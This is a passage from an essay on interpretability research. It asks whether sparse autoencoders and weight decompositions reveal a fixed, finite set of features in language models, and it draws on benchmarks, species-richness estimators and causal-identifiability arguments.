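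She should repeat this for several values of M, since a rule that gives about 8,000 whatever the value of M is useless. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a suitable range, from 3,072 to 12,288 planted features in a space of 768 dimensions.

Small experiments are somewhat encouraging. The sparse-parity networks had a plateau when the penalty was strong enough. In data with 16 planted features, Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs rose and levelled off along with recovery of the features. A researcher who did not know M might therefore choose the width at which runs agree most. But runs could also agree on composite latents, so she would have to test this rule on data where some features often occur together.

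Larger benchmarks often fix the width in advance. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to trees of general and specific features. Its creators recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features. This recommendation is reasonable for comparing SAE designs, but it assumes that a large set of true features exists. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes runs with all 16,384 entries, but neither these nor the runs of Korznikov and colleagues have surplus latents whose behaviour we could check.

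The benchmark does show that some plausible rules would fail. It treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature it most resembles, and combines false alarms and misses into one score, where 1 is perfect. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs had not separated.

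Reconstruction error was a particularly bad guide to how well an SAE recovered the features. In a matching pursuit SAE, the encoder chooses latents one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left over. These SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but were among the worst at recovering the features. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, the SAEs' reconstructions improved further, but they recovered the features less well.

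*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a useful control, a "perfect oracle" that has the directions and exact strengths of the 4,096 most common features. It also includes SAEs with random or shuffled weights. Any score for choosing a dictionary should rank the oracle first.

Suppose a rule found M in many artificial datasets but gave no stable number for a language model. The model might have no fixed set of features, or those it has might be unlike the planted ones. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could also plant continuous features and check whether the rule correctly gives no definite number for them.

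### How many features have the runs missed?

Ecologists often need to estimate how many species live somewhere without catching them all. One method, the Chao1 estimate, compares the species they have caught once with those they have caught twice:

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of species caught so far, f₁ is the number caught exactly once and f₂ is the number caught exactly twice. If many species have been caught only once, many more have probably not been caught at all.

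As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose repeated SAE runs find 10,000 distinct latents, of which 3,000 appear once and 1,500 appear twice. The estimate is

10,000 + 3,000² / (2 × 1,500) = 13,000

so the runs would have missed about 3,000.

The formula can be derived by assuming that every species is equally common. If the average number of catches per species is λ, the shares of species caught zero, one and two times are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. The square of the second divided by twice the third equals the first. When some species are rarer than others, more species go uncaught than the formula estimates, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

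Because each SAE run either contains a matching latent or does not, the estimate needs a small correction. For R runs, the second term should be multiplied by (R − 1)/R. If the numbers above came from ten runs, the estimate would be 12,700.

If there is a fixed set of features, adding runs should barely change the corrected estimate. Suppose there are 13,000 features and each has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in any run. Five runs would find about 8,700 and twenty would find about 12,850, but the corrected estimate would be about 13,000 both times. If instead the runs share some latents and the others are arbitrary divisions that never recur, each new run would add to f₁ but not to f₂. Doubling the number of runs would roughly quadruple the estimated number of missing features.

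The estimate also has to level off as width increases. SAEs do not sample features at random, because the loss favours common ones. At a given width, a rare feature may have almost no chance of getting a latent, however many runs the researcher does. A narrow dictionary could therefore give an estimate that is stable across runs but far too low. If the estimates were still rising at the widest dictionaries anyone could train, they would not decide between the readings.

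A continuous feature can look like a finite set in this test. Suppose each run places one latent at a random angle on a circle, and the researcher counts two latents as the same if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, two runs match about 25 per cent of the time, the rate expected if each latent were drawn at random from four equally likely features. With a threshold of 0.99, they match about 4.5 per cent of the time, as if there were 22 features. More runs could make the estimate stable at each threshold, but it would still differ between thresholds. The estimate supports a finite set only if it stays about the same over a reasonable range of thresholds.

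### Do the weights divide in the same way?

The nearest equivalent of the second microscope in Hacking's example is a method that divides the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. Each component should be simple, and only a few should be necessary on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims and uses a more scalable procedure.

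Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W approximately as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation vector points along v_c and adds that amount of u_c to the output. A second network estimates how important each piece is on each token. During training, the researchers weaken the pieces rated unimportant, sometimes by random amounts and sometimes by amounts chosen to disrupt the model's predictions as much as possible. The loss penalises any resulting change in those predictions, and it also penalises rating many pieces as important.

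This penalizes some kinds of splitting. Suppose one piece gives the right output on a hundred texts, and the method replaces it with ten narrow pieces that have nearly the same directions, each producing the full output on ten of the texts. On any given text, nine of these pieces are supposedly unimportant, so training may leave them switched on. The output could then be almost ten times as large as it should be.

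When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of pieces available in a weight decomposition from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number active at least once per million tokens leveled off, staying between 6,500 and 7,000. They report the same plateau in every model they have tried weight decomposition on, including toy models with known mechanisms. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live latents rose almost in proportion to width.

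This is the clearest plateau so far in a language model, and it supports the claim that some splitting comes from the method rather than the network. But the count depends on how you define an active piece. By another criterion, based on average importance, the main decomposition had 9,972 active pieces. The plateau might also have been at a different number if the researchers had chosen another weight for the loss term that encourages pieces to be important on fewer tokens.

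The pieces varied much more between runs than their number did. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece to the most similar one in a run with a different seed. The average similarity was 0.52 for the v vectors and 0.48 for the u vectors, compared with 0.13 for untrained vectors and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Similar counts in different runs do not mean that the runs found the same pieces.

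This also weakens one of the tests for splitting. Only 2.7 per cent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, while 57 per cent of the latents in a narrow transcoder had more than one match in a wider one. But decompositions of different sizes generally had low similarity, so a piece could lack multiple matches simply because nothing in the larger decomposition matched it.

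A researcher could test whether weights and activations give the same units by comparing the v vectors with SAE latents from the same place in the network. Even if the set of features is fixed, the match need not be one-to-one, because several weight pieces might respond to the same feature. But if no piece or combination of pieces treated sibling latents differently, those siblings would probably be products of the SAE. Close agreement would be strong evidence for the finite-set reading, though weaker than in Hacking's example, because both methods favor descriptions with few active parts. Partial agreement would be hard to interpret while the weight decompositions differ so much from one another.

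Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. They think there may be "an entire space" of equally good ones, all faithful to the network. They also suggest that future versions could let users choose the level of detail, from a short description of only the most important pieces to a longer one that fully recovers the model's performance. If features are relative to interests, we would expect a choice like this, but a fixed set of features that differ in importance would also allow it.

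### Do different purposes produce compatible lists?

A more direct test is to build several dictionaries for the same layer, each for a different purpose, such as reconstructing activations, preserving predictions or controlling a particular behaviour, and then try to combine them. If there is one fixed set of features, the combined list should grow more and more slowly as researchers add purposes, and it should work about as well for each purpose as a dictionary built for that purpose alone.

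Braun and colleagues provide part of this comparison. The latents in their end-to-end SAE, which preserved predictions and later activations, fell into two groups. One closely resembled latents in the standard SAE, and the other was very different. Two runs of the end-to-end SAE largely agreed, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

They also argue that if activations used a small, finite set of features, a standard SAE would find it. If that is right, the two objectives should have given nearly the same list, so their different results count against a small set. But SAEs often fail to recover even small sets of planted features, so the training could have caused the disagreement. Both groups of latents could also belong to one larger set.

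Purposes can differ more sharply than this. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary for a single task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear. To find the direction for "Mary comes next", they averaged the activation vectors over all sentences where that was true and subtracted the overall average.

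They then compared this dictionary with SAEs trained on the task's sentences or on ordinary text. Both kinds of SAE had interpretable latents for the task. Some SAEs trained on the task's sentences could be used to edit the attributes about as well as the purpose-built dictionary, although SAEs also tended to split what seemed to be one concept across many latents. Two different lists of features could therefore serve the same purpose almost equally well.

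However, Makelov and colleagues found that some choices of attributes approximated the activations poorly. A more flexible set of attributes produced features that were close to the original ones after something like a change of variables. So on this task, some descriptions fit the network poorly and others were nearly equivalent, which is consistent with both a fixed set of features and the grain claim.

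Even if the combined list stopped growing, it might not support the finite-set reading. Suppose one dictionary describes points in a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another uses the two diagonals. The combined list has four directions, but either pair is enough. If one later part of the network responds to the horizontal direction and another to a diagonal, a defender of the finite-set reading can count both as true features. But each neuron in the next layer responds to its own direction, so this rule could produce a finite list that merely copies the network's weights. To support the finite-set reading, the combined list has to stay much shorter than that and still work for new purposes. If each purpose needs a different selection of latents from the list, the result fits both readings.

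### What can no test decide?

Some distinctions can be detected only by interacting with the network in the right way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a researcher who only observes activations cannot tell apart features that always occur together.

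Joshi and colleagues conclude that evidence identifies a class of descriptions that fit everything the researcher has done, but does not single out one of them. This does not by itself make features relative to interests. A metal filing can be magnetised before anyone tests it with a magnet, and a network might likewise have features that no one can yet detect. But if two descriptions predicted the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment could determine which of them listed the true features.

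We also cannot determine by experiment how small an effect must be before it stops counting. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging ways to weaken unimportant pieces, a longer search found combinations that drastically changed the predictions. But requiring complete robustness could rule out good, short descriptions because of tiny effects that almost never matter. They suggest requiring robustness to the changes a researcher might realistically make, so what counts as important depends partly on her plans.

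Nobody could refute the bare claim that the list of features is finite, since the list might be too long for any dictionary to cover.

There is still a limit on how much of such a list could come from the network. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and each direction in one of its layers takes 768 numbers. At equal precision, a list of more than about 160,000 unrelated directions would therefore take more numbers to specify than the whole network. A longer list is possible only if its entries follow from a smaller number of parts or the texts supply some of the detail. In the first case, the parts are better candidates for the true features than the entries are, and in the second, the network alone does not determine the list.

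The finite-set reading can also make predictions about widths that researchers can reach. If a latent matches a true feature, it should not split in a wider dictionary, at least once researchers have removed the incentives for composite latents and tiling. Latents for common features should stop splitting first, and the share of latents that no longer split should grow with width. This pattern could be good evidence for a fixed set even if researchers never found all of it. But if every latent kept splitting even under those conditions, the claim that splitting must eventually end would no longer predict anything researchers could observe.
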